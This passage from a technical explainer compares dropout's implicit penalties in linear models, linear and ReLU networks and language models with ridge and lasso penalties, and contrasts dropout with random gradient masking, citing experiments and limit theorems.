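On six text-classification tasks, their quadratic approximation to dropout was between 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty. Because the penalty doesn't depend on labels, they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which raised accuracy further on five of the six tasks. On a standard set of 25,000 labelled film reviews, their best version, which used single words, word pairs and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, reached 91.98% accuracy, against 91.22% for the best earlier method. Neural language models have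 since overtaken linear classifiers like these, but the experiments are still useful for comparing the two penalties on the same model.

### A penalty that stops growing

The quadratic approximation is poor for large coefficients. Suppose a model has one feature, equal to 1 in every sample, and q = 0.5. The table compares the exact dropout penalty with the approximation and with an ℓ2 penalty with the same curvature at zero.

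| Coefficient | Exact dropout penalty | Quadratic approximation | ℓ2 penalty, w²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.083 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 | 12.5 |

As the weight grows, the exact penalty levels off at 0.347, while the ℓ2 penalty grows without limit and the approximation falls back towards zero. Wager and colleagues found that the approximation worked well for most of a training run on newsgroup posts with 22,000 features, but got worse once the model's predictions became very confident.

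Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove that if only one coefficient is non-zero, the exact penalty never exceeds (1 − q) × log 2 times the share of samples in which its feature is non-zero. The bound does not depend on the size of the coefficient or the scale of the feature. For a feature that is non-zero in 1% of samples, the bound is 0.0035 at q = 0.5, so the exact penalty on rare features is also small.

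Dropout may therefore fail to keep the coefficients finite. If a feature never points to the wrong label, increasing its coefficient always lowers the averaged loss, so the loss has no minimum. This happens with the earlier sample with feature values (2, 1) and label +1, whereas an ℓ2 penalty keeps the coefficients finite for that sample.

The penalty can fall as a coefficient grows. Take a sample with feature values (1, 1), q = 0.5 and a second coefficient of 4. Raising the first coefficient from 0 to 4 lowers the penalty from 0.33 to 0.17. With one non-zero coefficient, half of the masks set the linear predictor to zero, but with two, only a quarter do. Neither the ridge nor the lasso penalty can fall this way.

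The dropout penalty on a logistic model is not convex, as an example with features that pull in opposite directions shows. For a sample with feature values (1, −1) and q = 0.5, the penalty is 0.35 at both (10, 0) and (0, 10). At the midpoint, (5, 5), it is 2.15, but a convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The two contributions cancel there in the full model, but half of the masks remove exactly one of them and leave a large score. The penalty grows without limit as both coefficients increase in proportion. The averaged loss is still convex, because it is an average of convex losses over the masks.

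### When dropout beats an ℓ2 penalty, and when it loses

Helmbold and Long construct pairs of data sources where, at the same settings, one method does well on the first source and badly on the second, and the other method does the reverse. They assume unlimited data, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results. In their simplest pair, every sample has the label +1.

| Better method | Samples (x₁, x₂) and their shares | All samples correct if |
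|---|---|---|
| Dropout | (1, 0): 3/7; (−0.001, 1): 3/7; (0.1, −1): 1/7 | w₁ is 10 to 1,000 times w₂ |
| ℓ2 penalty | (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1): 1/3 each | w₁ is 0.91 to 1.1 times w₂ |

On the first source, a model trained with dropout classifies every sample correctly for any keep probability of at least 0.5. A model trained with an ℓ2 penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of squared coefficients added to the average loss, misclassifies at least a seventh of the samples for λ between 0.01 and 1. The first feature is almost never wrong, so dropout penalises a very large coefficient on it only slightly, whereas the ℓ2 penalty keeps that coefficient below ten times the second feature's coefficient.

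On the second source, a classifier trained with an ℓ2 penalty makes no errors for λ up to 0.02, while one trained with dropout at a keep probability of 2/3 or less misclassifies at least a third of the samples. The correct classifier needs both features at nearly equal weight. When dropout removes the first feature, the second points to the wrong label in two samples out of three, which pushes its coefficient down too far. A lasso penalty with a strength of 0.01 also succeeds on the second source and fails on the first.

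The results compare the methods at fixed settings, not at their best. Each source has a classifier that fits it perfectly, and ℓ2-penalised solutions tend to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero, so a small enough λ works on both sources.

Dropout and an ℓ2 penalty can also give different classifiers when there are many features. In one source's example, the first feature is right 90% of the time, and exactly d/2 of the other d − 1 features are right in every sample, so a majority vote among them is always correct. A weak ℓ2 penalty finds a perfect classifier, but dropout with q = 0.5 and more than 125 features gives one that is wrong on at least 10% of samples. The correct features outnumber the wrong ones by only one, so randomly dropping features easily overturns the majority, and dropout therefore puts too much weight on the first feature.

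In the matching source that favours dropout, one very accurate feature has tiny values and many unreliable features have values of 1 or −1. The model trained with dropout relies on the accurate feature, while the model trained with an ℓ2 penalty has an error of at least 30%. But for 1,000 features, the theorem requires the accurate feature's values to be below about 10⁻⁷. The ℓ2 penalty fails largely because its effect depends on the features' units, and the theorem doesn't cover ℓ2 penalties on standardised features.

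Hinton and colleagues recommended dropout for neural networks partly to prevent co-adaptation. Helmbold and Long call two coefficients co-adapted if they lower the loss together but each alone raises it. In their example, 64% of samples have feature values (10, 9) and label +1, 32% have (9, 10) and label −1, and the rest have much smaller values. The difference between the features predicts the label. An ℓ2 penalty with λ = 0.01 gives coefficients of 2.8 and −2.75 and a loss of 0.06. Setting one coefficient to zero raises the loss to 15 or 8, while setting both to zero gives 0.69. Dropout with q = 0.5 gives coefficients of 0.035 and 0.014, which are not co-adapted but misclassify the whole 32%. When Helmbold and Long change all the labels to +1, dropout succeeds and the ℓ2 penalty fails.

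Much of this contrast comes from the difference in strength between the two penalties. The average square of the first feature is about 90, so for small coefficients the dropout penalty on that feature's coefficient is more than 2,000 times the ℓ2 penalty. A strong enough ℓ2 penalty would make the coefficient vector point along the average of y times the features. Both coefficients would then be positive, so the model would fail on the original labels and succeed on the changed ones, as it does with dropout.

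## What penalty does dropout put on a multi-layer network?

Dropout on the input features of a linear regression adds a ridge penalty to the averaged loss, but dropout on a network's hidden units adds a different penalty. In a two-layer linear network with several outputs, hidden-unit dropout subtracts the same amount from every singular value of the network's overall matrix and sets any smaller than that amount to zero, as the lasso does with coefficients. If the network has only one output, the same dropout scales down the least-squares solution.

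### The penalty for a two-layer linear network

In a linear network with one hidden layer of m units, unit j computes hⱼ, the sum of the inputs weighted by its incoming weights vⱼ, and passes it to the outputs through its outgoing weights uⱼ. The network therefore multiplies the inputs by the matrix W = u₁v₁' + … + u_m v_m'.

If dropout keeps each unit with probability q, the variance that unit j adds, summed over the outputs, is (1/q − 1)‖uⱼ‖²hⱼ². As in linear regression, the loss averaged over masks is the squared error of the full network plus this variance. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, hⱼ² averages ‖vⱼ‖² over the samples. With λ = 1/q − 1, the dropout penalty is therefore

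λ × (‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + … + ‖u_m‖²‖v_m‖²).

*Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues, 2017) derives the same formula for the problem of approximating a known matrix by a product of two factors, where dropout removes matching columns from both.

### From hidden units to singular values

Many choices of weights give the same W but different penalties. Suppose W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the network has two units. If one unit produces the 3 and the other the 1, the penalty is λ(9 + 1) = 10λ. The same W also results if the first unit has (1.22, 0.71) as both its incoming and outgoing weights, and the second has (1.22, −0.71) as both. Each of these vectors has a squared norm of 2, so each unit adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum and the penalty is λ(4 + 4) = 8λ.

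No other choice does better. For a given total of the products ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖, the sum of their squares is smallest when all m products are equal, and it is then the squared total divided by m. The total itself can't be below the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, prove that one set of weights reaches both limits at once, so the smallest penalty for a given W is

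(λ/m) × (nuclear norm of W)².

In the example this is λ × 4²/2 = 8λ. At every minimiser of the averaged loss, all units must therefore contribute equally to the penalty, because otherwise different weights would make the same predictions with a lower penalty.

### A matrix with two singular values

Suppose the least-squares matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and the network again has two hidden units. The best replacements a and b minimise

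(a − 3)² + (b − 1)² + (λ/2)(a + b)².

While a and b are both positive, setting the slopes to zero gives a = 3 − μ and b = 1 − μ, where μ = (λ/2)(a + b). Solving for μ gives μ = 2λ/(1 + λ), which equals 2(1 − q). Once μ reaches 1, b is zero and a is 3/(1 + λ/2).

| Keep probability q | Dropout on the hidden units | Dropout on the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8, 0.8 | 2.7, 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.6, 0.6 | 2.4, 0.8 |
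| 0.5 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.2 |

Dropout on the inputs multiplies both singular values by q, as ridge would. Dropout on the hidden units subtracts the same amount from each, down to a minimum of zero, and reduces the rank from 2 to 1 at q = 0.5. With three hidden units and singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2, hidden-unit dropout at q = 0.5 gives 2.2, 0.2 and 0.

Because the penalty squares the nuclear norm, the threshold μ scales in proportion to the matrix, whereas a lasso user sets τ in advance. With two units and q = 0.5, the second singular value becomes zero whenever it is at most a third of the first. Dropout never removes the largest singular value, though a strong enough lasso penalty removes everything.

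Ridge gives the same matrix W as dropout if we apply it to the weights of both layers. In a diagonal network, a ridge penalty on the two factors amounts to a lasso penalty on their product. The same algebra here gives a penalty on the nuclear norm of W. In the example with three singular values, a ridge penalty of μ = 0.8 times the sum of all squared weights would also give 2.2, 0.2 and 0. Ridge and dropout can still divide W among the hidden units differently, because only dropout requires the units to contribute equally.

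### Wider networks need more dropout

The penalty is proportional to λ/m, so at a fixed keep probability it weakens as the network gets wider. Cavazza and colleagues show this by replacing every unit with two copies whose weights are all multiplied by 0.71, which leaves W unchanged and halves the penalty. If the width is free to grow, the penalty can be made arbitrarily small.

Keeping λ/m at 1 would require q = 1/(1 + m). With 100 units, about one would be on at a time. Cavazza and colleagues tested lowering q as the width grows, using a noisy 100 × 100 matrix whose underlying rank was 10. With q fixed at 0.9, dropout hardly changed the small singular values. When q fell with the width, the solution had the correct rank.

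The formula describes the averaged loss. In very wide networks, the penalty affects training only at learning rates of order 1/width, as Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) find in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*. For linear networks with more layers, *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) proves that the squared nuclear norm of the overall matrix is, up to a constant, the largest convex function that lies below the dropout penalty.

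### Networks with a single output

With one output, W is a single row of coefficients w with only one singular value, so there is no rank to reduce. Even with correlated inputs, the penalty is smallest when all the units are identical, and it then equals λ/m times the average squared prediction. Minimising the squared error plus this penalty divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ/m.

For the two standardised features with correlation 0.9 and least-squares coefficients 3 and 1, dropout on ten hidden units with q = 0.5 gives coefficients of 2.73 and 0.91. Dropout on the inputs gave 1.40 and 1.22, because it pulls the coefficients of correlated features together.

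Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Dropout* that this uniform scaling does not usefully limit the model's complexity. The penalty depends only on the predictions for the training samples, so two sets of coefficients that make the same predictions there get the same penalty.

### Film ratings

Matrix completion does have a rank to reduce. Arora and colleagues show that dropout on the factors again penalises a squared nuclear norm divided by m, but the norm is taken after multiplying each row and column by the square root of its sampling frequency. Rows and columns with few known entries are therefore penalised less, much as rare words are when dropout is applied to the inputs of a text classifier.

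They tested this on 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives the root mean squared test error in rating points. The last two columns use whichever dropout rate (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4) gave the lowest test error.

| Width m | No dropout, end of training | No dropout, best step | Dropout (rate) | λ/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 (0.1) | 0.0037 |
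| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 (0.3) | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.774 (0.3) | 0.0039 |
| 150 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.772 (0.4) | 0.0044 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.772 (0.4) | 0.0035 |

Without dropout, wider factors overfit more by the end of training. Stopping at the best step, chosen on the test set, undoes much of this overfitting, but dropout at the best rate is still 0.012 to 0.014 better. The best dropout rate rises with the width while λ/m stays in a narrow range, as the formula predicts. For the two widest models, the best rate could be above 0.4, the highest rate tested.

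### ReLU networks and the path norm

The variance calculation works for any hidden unit, linear or not. With squared error and dropout on the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network, Arora and colleagues obtain the exact penalty

λ × the sum over units of ‖uⱼ‖² × (average squared output of unit j).

If the inputs are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and are distributed symmetrically around zero, the ReLU halves the mean square of its input. The penalty is then (λ/2) times the sum of ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖². This sum is the squared path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. For example, a unit with incoming weights 2 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 3 has two paths, which contribute 36 and 9.

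Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the network's predictions nor the path norm, but it raises the sum of squared weights for this unit from 14 to 22.25. The rescaling therefore increases the ridge penalty and leaves the dropout penalty unchanged.

The dropout penalty doesn't cap the size of the weights either. A unit whose output is close to zero on nearly all samples can have very large incoming weights and still add very little to the penalty. To prove that a small penalty limits overfitting, Arora and colleagues have to assume that the ReLU never removes more than a fixed share of the average square of any unit's input.

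In their experiments on networks that distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s, higher dropout rates made hidden units contribute more equally to the output and reduced the gap between training and test error at every width. The contributions became less equal as the networks got wider, which fits a penalty that weakens with width.

### Exact training equations

A penalty determines which weights are best for the averaged loss, but not how dropout changes the weights during training. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) derive equations for these changes that are exact as the input dimension goes to infinity. In their simplified setting, a two-layer "student" network learns from labels that a fixed "teacher" network generates with added noise, and every training step uses a new sample.

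In their main example, the student has two hidden units and the teacher has one. Each student unit learns the teacher's weights plus a random error. Without dropout, both units train on the same samples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout at a keep probability of 0.68, the units often train on different samples, so their errors are less correlated and partly cancel. Each unit is less well aligned with the teacher, but the whole network predicts better.

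The best keep probability falls as label noise rises. For two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1, their formula for early training reduces to

4q² + 3q = 2/(1/3 + σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance and 1/3 is the variance of the teacher's output. The solution is q = 0.91 without noise, 0.59 for σ² = 0.3 and 0.34 for σ² = 1. Ridge behaves similarly, because its best λ is also larger when the outcomes are noisier.

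The best keep probability also depends on the learning rate. When the two are tuned together, the best choice early in training is no dropout and a learning rate that falls as the noise rises, so dropout is partly a substitute for smaller steps. With very small steps, the best keep probability in the middle phase of training stays above about 0.92, and dropout improves the error only modestly.

Too much dropout can also stop the network from learning separate features. Mori and Mignacco find that, with equally many student and teacher units and small steps, each student unit eventually specialises in one teacher unit if q is above a threshold. Below the threshold, every student unit stays equally aligned with every teacher unit. When labels are very noisy, the unspecialised network can predict better than the specialised one.

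### Language models that see each text once

Large language models usually train on far more text than they can memorise, often in a single pass. If dropout acts as a penalty, it should hurt these models. Each batch of text is new, so the training loss is already a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, and a penalty pulls the weights away from the minimum of that loss. Similarly, in ridge regression the best λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows.

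Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, along with "early dropout", which they switched off after the first 35% of training. They trained models that fill in missing words (BERT) and models that predict the next word (Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters). Models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. They also did better on grammar and question answering, and marginally better on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a separate comparison of rates 0, 0.15 and 0.3 on the largest model, averaged over three runs, results worsened as the rate rose.

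Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well on models trained with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. This would fit the way dropout spreads work equally in linear networks, but the experiment did not look for the copies directly.

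### Language models that see the same text many times

Repeating text creates the overfitting that a penalty could reduce. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how much a repeated token (a word or piece of a word) helps compared with a new one. A token repeated in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four to five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. A penalty should therefore help little in the first few passes.

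In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. They fixed the total number of training tokens and reduced the number of unique ones, so that the models saw each token up to 1,024 times. High dropout rates hurt performance when there was little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from repetition when there was a lot.

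The effect was large enough to change which architecture was better. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, beat ordinary models on unique data but fell behind after 32 repetitions of the data. With strong dropout, they were still ahead after 64. No method matched training on the same amount of unique text.

Dropout also made these models depend less on any one subnetwork. Jha and colleagues switched off one expert at a time in the trained models. At every level of repetition, the typical increase in loss was smaller in the models trained with dropout.

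Chai and Xiong found a similar pattern with another kind of random noise, which splits words into different pieces each time the model sees the text. It helped only when the text was repeated many times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested setting the dropout rate to zero for the first pass through the data and raising it with each later pass.

It is less clear whether dropout does something here that ridge can't. Jha and colleagues also varied weight decay, the usual form of ridge in large networks, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Values from 0.05 to 0.4 made almost no difference. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that much larger values work best when models train repeatedly on only 200 million tokens. The standard value is 0.1, but the best was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters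 and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. The largest model did worse than one less than half its size at the standard value, but the loss fell steadily as models grew once weight decay was tuned. Jha and colleagues probably didn't test large enough values to show what a ridge-like penalty can do.

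## Does training with dropout reach the penalised solution?

The dropout penalties derived so far describe the loss averaged over all random masks, but training draws one mask at a time. In linear regression, the coefficients still reach the penalised solution on average, though they keep fluctuating around it if the features are correlated. In very wide networks at ordinary settings, the penalty has almost no effect, and dropout behaves as if it updated a random subset of units at each step.

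### The average gradient and the noise

The gradient that dropout computes at each step is the sum of the gradient of the loss without dropout, the gradient of the dropout penalty, and noise that depends on the mask and averages to zero over all masks. The first two terms add up to the gradient of the averaged loss.

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) calls the effect of the penalty explicit and the effect of the noise implicit. The two are easy to confuse because changing the keep probability changes both.

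### Linear regression

Clara and colleagues study gradient descent with dropout on a linear regression, using all the training samples and a new mask at every step. They leave out the division by q during training. For the two features with correlation 0.9 and least-squares coefficients 3 and 1, the averaged loss with q = 0.5 has its minimum at 2.80 and 2.44. Multiplying these by q after training gives the weighted-ridge solution, 1.40 and 1.22.

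The mean of the coefficients over all possible masks follows ordinary gradient descent on the averaged loss, so it approaches the minimum geometrically. With step size η = 0.025, its distance from the minimum shrinks by 1.8% per step along one eigenvector and by 0.7% along the other. After 1,000 steps, about 0.1% of the slower component is left. Without dropout, the distance between the contrast of the two coefficients and its least-squares value would shrink by only 0.25% per step, because the data vary little in that direction.

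In a single run, the coefficients do not stay at the minimum. Suppose they are exactly there and the mask keeps the first feature. If the mask drops the second feature, the gradient step raises the first coefficient by 0.027. If it keeps the second feature, the two features together predict too much, and the step lowers the first coefficient by 0.027. The two cases are equally likely, so the changes cancel on average.

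The coefficients therefore never settle, and in the long run they vary around 2.80 and 2.44 with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14. Dividing the step size η by ten reduces both standard deviations to about 0.04, because the variance is roughly proportional to η. With uncorrelated features, the gradient for one coefficient does not depend on whether the mask keeps the other feature. Both gradients are then zero at the minimum for every mask, so a single run converges.

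Clara and colleagues prove that the extra variance remains whenever every feature is correlated with at least one other, X'X is invertible and the step size is small enough. In the notation used here, the long-run variance of each coefficient exceeds that of the penalised solution by at least

η × q(1 − q)² × s_min × r² × σ² / (2n × s_max³),

where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of X'X/n and r is the smallest non-zero covariance between two features, ignoring its sign. This bound shows that the extra variance is positive but says little about its size. With 100 samples and σ² = 1, it is about 0.0000002 in the example, while the actual extra variances are about 0.015 and 0.020.

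The fluctuations only make the estimate worse. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, least squares has the lowest variance among unbiased linear estimators. Clara and colleagues extend this theorem to show that the penalised solution has the lowest variance among all estimators that have the same mean and are linear in the outcomes, up to a constant. After many steps, the fluctuations are almost uncorrelated with the penalised solution, so their variance adds to its variance.

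### Averaging the coefficients over training

Averaging the coefficients over all training steps removes the extra variance. Clara and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between this average and the penalised solution falls to zero as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Their bound also has a term that falls as 1/t² but is proportional to 1/(ηq)³, so a very small step size η can delay the benefit of averaging.

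*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) proves that the distribution of the coefficients converges to the same long-run distribution from any starting point. It also shows that the error of the coefficients averaged over the steps is approximately Gaussian after many steps. Confidence intervals based on this result had close to their intended coverage in simulations with large samples.

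The result holds even when there are more features than samples. With a single sample that has feature values (2, 1) and outcome 5, plain gradient descent reaches an exact fit that depends on where it starts. Dropout with q = 0.5 has the same long-run mean from every starting point, which is (0.83, 1.67) after the final multiplication by q.

### Masking only the gradient

Clara and colleagues also analyse a simpler procedure, which computes the gradient using all features and then updates only a random subset of the coefficients. The usual explanations of dropout do not apply here, because the model always predicts with every feature.

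This procedure converges to the ordinary least-squares solution if X'X is invertible and the steps are small enough. At that solution the full gradient is zero, so the masked gradient is also zero. The table compares the procedures on the two correlated features, with q = 0.5 and η = 0.025.

| Procedure | Long-run mean | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, final coefficients | 1.40, 1.22 | 0.06, 0.07 |
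| Dropout, average over all steps | 1.40, 1.22 | 0 |
| Gradient-only masking | 3, 1 | 0 |

The first two rows include the final multiplication by q, which gradient-only masking does not need.

Stopping gradient-only masking early still shrinks the coefficients, but only as much as plain gradient descent would with step size ηq. After 1,000 steps in the example, the mean coefficients are 2.71 and 1.29.

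With more features than samples, the masks can also determine which exact fit the training reaches. Suppose the only sample has features (2, 1) and outcome 5, the coefficients start at zero, and the step size is 0.25. If the first mask updates only the first coefficient, the first step gives (2.5, 0), which fits exactly, so training stops. Other sequences of masks lead to other exact fits, while plain gradient descent from zero always gives (2, 1). Masking only the gradient therefore doesn't guarantee the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

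### Noise that improves language models

The noise is harmful in linear regression, but Wei and colleagues found that it helped neural networks trained on small amounts of text. At each step, they averaged the loss over k dropout masks instead of using one. This divides the variance of the dropout noise by k without changing the expected loss, so k would make no difference if only the penalty mattered.

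They trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older type of language model, on Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million words or word pieces) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million). The table shows the lowest perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word or word piece, so lower is better.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.2 | 144.1 |
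| Best ridge penalty | 112.0 | 137.5 |
| Dropout, 1 mask | 73.8 | 91.0 |
| Dropout, 8 masks | 83.8 | 95.9 |
| Dropout, 32 masks | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Approximate dropout penalty | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| Approximate penalty plus noise | 73.0 | 84.6 |

Adding noise back to the eight-mask version restored the performance of ordinary dropout, which confirms that the noise caused the difference in performance. On Penn Treebank, dropout with 32 masks achieved about two thirds of the improvement that ordinary dropout did, so most of the benefit came from the penalty.

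The approximate penalty extends the quadratic approximation for logistic regression to deep networks. It penalises each hidden unit's squared output, weighted by how sharply the loss curves as that output changes. As in logistic regression, the weight is largest where the model is uncertain. When Wei and colleagues replaced this weighting with an equal weight for every possible next word, perplexity on Penn Treebank rose to 108.8, almost as high as with ridge.

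The effect of the noise disappeared on a larger data set, WikiText-103, which has 103 million words or word pieces. A transformer trained on it had a perplexity of 29.5 without regularisation, 23.4 with one dropout mask and 23.1 with four. On a fifth of that text, the perplexity was 47.4 with four masks, slightly worse than the 46.1 with one.

### Three effects in a wide network

Chizat and colleagues analyse dropout in two-layer networks whose width m grows to infinity. They use mean-field scaling, in which the network's output is the average of the m units' outputs and the learning rate is multiplied by m. Each unit's weights then move by an amount that does not shrink with width, unlike in the kernel regime.

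When the mask keeps a unit, dropout multiplies its output and its update by 1/q. Chizat and colleagues split the result into three effects. The sizes below are for 4,000 units with outputs of about 1 and q = 0.5.

- Propagation noise is the random error in the network's output caused by switching off units. Its standard deviation is √((1/q − 1)/m), or 0.016 here, because the errors from many units largely cancel.
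- The random metric is the random choice of which units to update. At each step, about half of the units take a step of double size and the rest do not move. This effect does not shrink with width. It is the same as gradient-only masking.
- The penalty arises because a unit is updated only when it is switched on, and its share of the output is then doubled. Each update therefore overestimates how much the unit contributes to the output. On average this reduces the unit's output, with a strength of (1/q − 1)/m, or 0.00025.

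### Which effects survive as the width grows

Two ratios determine which effects remain in the limit. The ratio η/q is a unit's step size when it is updated, and 1/(mq) is the inverse of the average number of active units. Gradient masking persists if η/q stays above zero, and the penalty persists if 1/(mq) does. Propagation noise persists only if both do.

| Settings as the width m grows | Effects that remain |
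|---|---|
| q and η fixed | Gradient masking |
| q fixed, η falls to zero | None |
| q and η fall in proportion, but more slowly than 1/m | Gradient masking |
| q proportional to 1/m, η falls faster than 1/m | Penalty |
| q and η both proportional to 1/m | All three |

Chizat and colleagues prove the first four cases and give an informal argument for the last. In a network with 4,000 units, a keep probability of order 1/m would leave only a few units active at each step. A learning rate of order 1/m would be around 0.00025, so training would take far too long. In the fourth case, dropout follows the same path as gradient descent with the penalty added directly to the loss. Anyone who wants the penalty in a wide network can therefore add it to the loss and keep an ordinary learning rate.

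The first case is the usual one in practice. Dropout then acts like gradient-only masking, which gives the least-squares solution in linear regression.

Gradient masking can still help in networks. The network's output is an average over units, so doubling the steps of half the units changes it about as much as taking normal steps with all of them. Training would become unstable if all units took large steps, but individual units can take larger steps if the average step stays small enough. Chizat and colleagues show this for a single training step in a very wide network, provided most of the curvature of the loss comes from the combined change in output.

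### A test with 4,000 units

Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s. They ran 40,000 steps at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared no dropout, ordinary dropout, masks in the forward pass only, masks in the backward pass only, and independent masks in the two passes.

Masking only the backward pass (gradient-only masking) almost matched the test loss of ordinary dropout. Adding independent masks in the forward pass did not improve on this and sometimes made the results worse. Ordinary dropout uses the same mask in both passes, which produces the penalty, so the penalty probably explains its slight advantage.

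The benefit depends on the task. In another experiment, a network learned to imitate a smaller fixed network from 500 samples. Plain gradient descent and gradient-only masking predicted almost equally well, and both did better than dropout, whose propagation noise was harmful in this task.

### Deep residual networks

The theorems of Chizat and colleagues cover two-layer networks whose unit outputs are bounded and change smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) extends the result to residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to a running vector. Transformers also have this structure.

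In a network with L layers of M units each, the gap between dropout and gradient-only masking is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM), up to a logarithmic factor, if the masks are independent. Here the keep probability, the number of training steps and the size of the running vector are fixed. If a mask removes whole layers at random, the second term becomes 1/√L, because the units in a layer are then dropped together and their randomness doesn't average out.

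The second term also grows with the square root of the running vector's size, according to a calculation that Maass and Chizat do not prove in full. For 32 layers of 4,096 units and a running vector of 1,024 numbers, the term is 0.09 if the masks are independent and 5.7 if they remove whole layers, ignoring constants. In the whole-layer case, the bound is too large to show that the two methods behave alike.

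Maass and Chizat trained residual networks on the same task of distinguishing 4s from 7s, with a running vector of only 10 numbers. The gap after 50 steps shrank at the predicted rates as the networks grew. Test loss was almost the same with dropout and gradient-only masking, but different without masks.

Dropout noise does not average out as the network widens in two important cases. In the kernel regime, the sum over units has a factor of 1/√m instead of 1/m. The propagation noise in the output then has variance (1/q − 1) times the average squared unit output, however wide the network is, so dropout cannot match gradient-only masking. Noise from dropout on the first and last layers, which many practitioners use, also remains in the limits that Maass and Chizat prove.

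### Masked updates in language models

Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, test gradient masking without dropout. At each step, their method skips the update of each block of weights with probability 0.5 and doubles the updates it keeps. It still uses every gradient to update the optimiser's running averages. For a language model with 130 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 22.6 with RMSProp, the optimiser they started from, to 21.8. Masking individual weights instead of blocks gave almost the same result.

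Joo and colleagues explain the improvement through the curvature of the loss. Suppose a full step changes one weight by Δ, and the loss has curvature h in that weight. A step of 0 or 2Δ, with equal probability, has the same average as the full step, but the expected loss is hΔ²/2 higher than after the full step. They interpret this extra loss as a penalty on steps in sharp directions, which would lead training to flatter regions.

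The average update is the same with and without the mask, so the optimiser does not minimise the extra term. For a given step in a direction of positive curvature, the mask raises the expected loss. Any benefit must come from how the random steps change the later path of training.

Joo and colleagues got larger improvements by also scaling each update by how well the current gradient agrees with recent ones. In a model with one billion parameters, their method reached a perplexity of 13.7, compared with 16.4 for the widely used Adam optimiser. The method makes steps smaller on average as well as random, so the improvement cannot be due to masking alone.

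Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that dropout hurt language models trained on each text once. Maass and Chizat suggest that the penalty and the propagation noise may be the undesirable parts of dropout in large networks. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing the two methods on the same large model. The blocks that Joo and colleagues mask are also much larger than single units.

### Networks of finite size

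The limit results cover a fixed amount of training, but the effect of a weak penalty can add up over a long run. Chizat and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.25 for 40,000 steps, so the step sizes sum to 10,000. At q = 0.6, the penalty's strength is 0.67/4,000, and the product of the two is about 1.7. This rough calculation suggests that the penalty could have had a noticeable effect by the end of training even with 4,000 units. That fits their observation that dropout and gradient-only masking had matching losses early in training. It also helps to explain why the penalty formula predicted the best dropout rates for the film ratings, where the models had at most 190 units.

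The WikiText-103 results are harder to reconcile with the view that dropout is mainly gradient masking. Averaging over four masks makes the updates less random, which should have removed much of the benefit of gradient masking, but perplexity did not get worse. The approximate penalty alone reached a perplexity of 24.1, achieving about 88% of the improvement from dropout. In that transformer, the penalty seems to have mattered more than the random updates. The network was not in the mean-field setting of the theorems, and it saw the same text many times.

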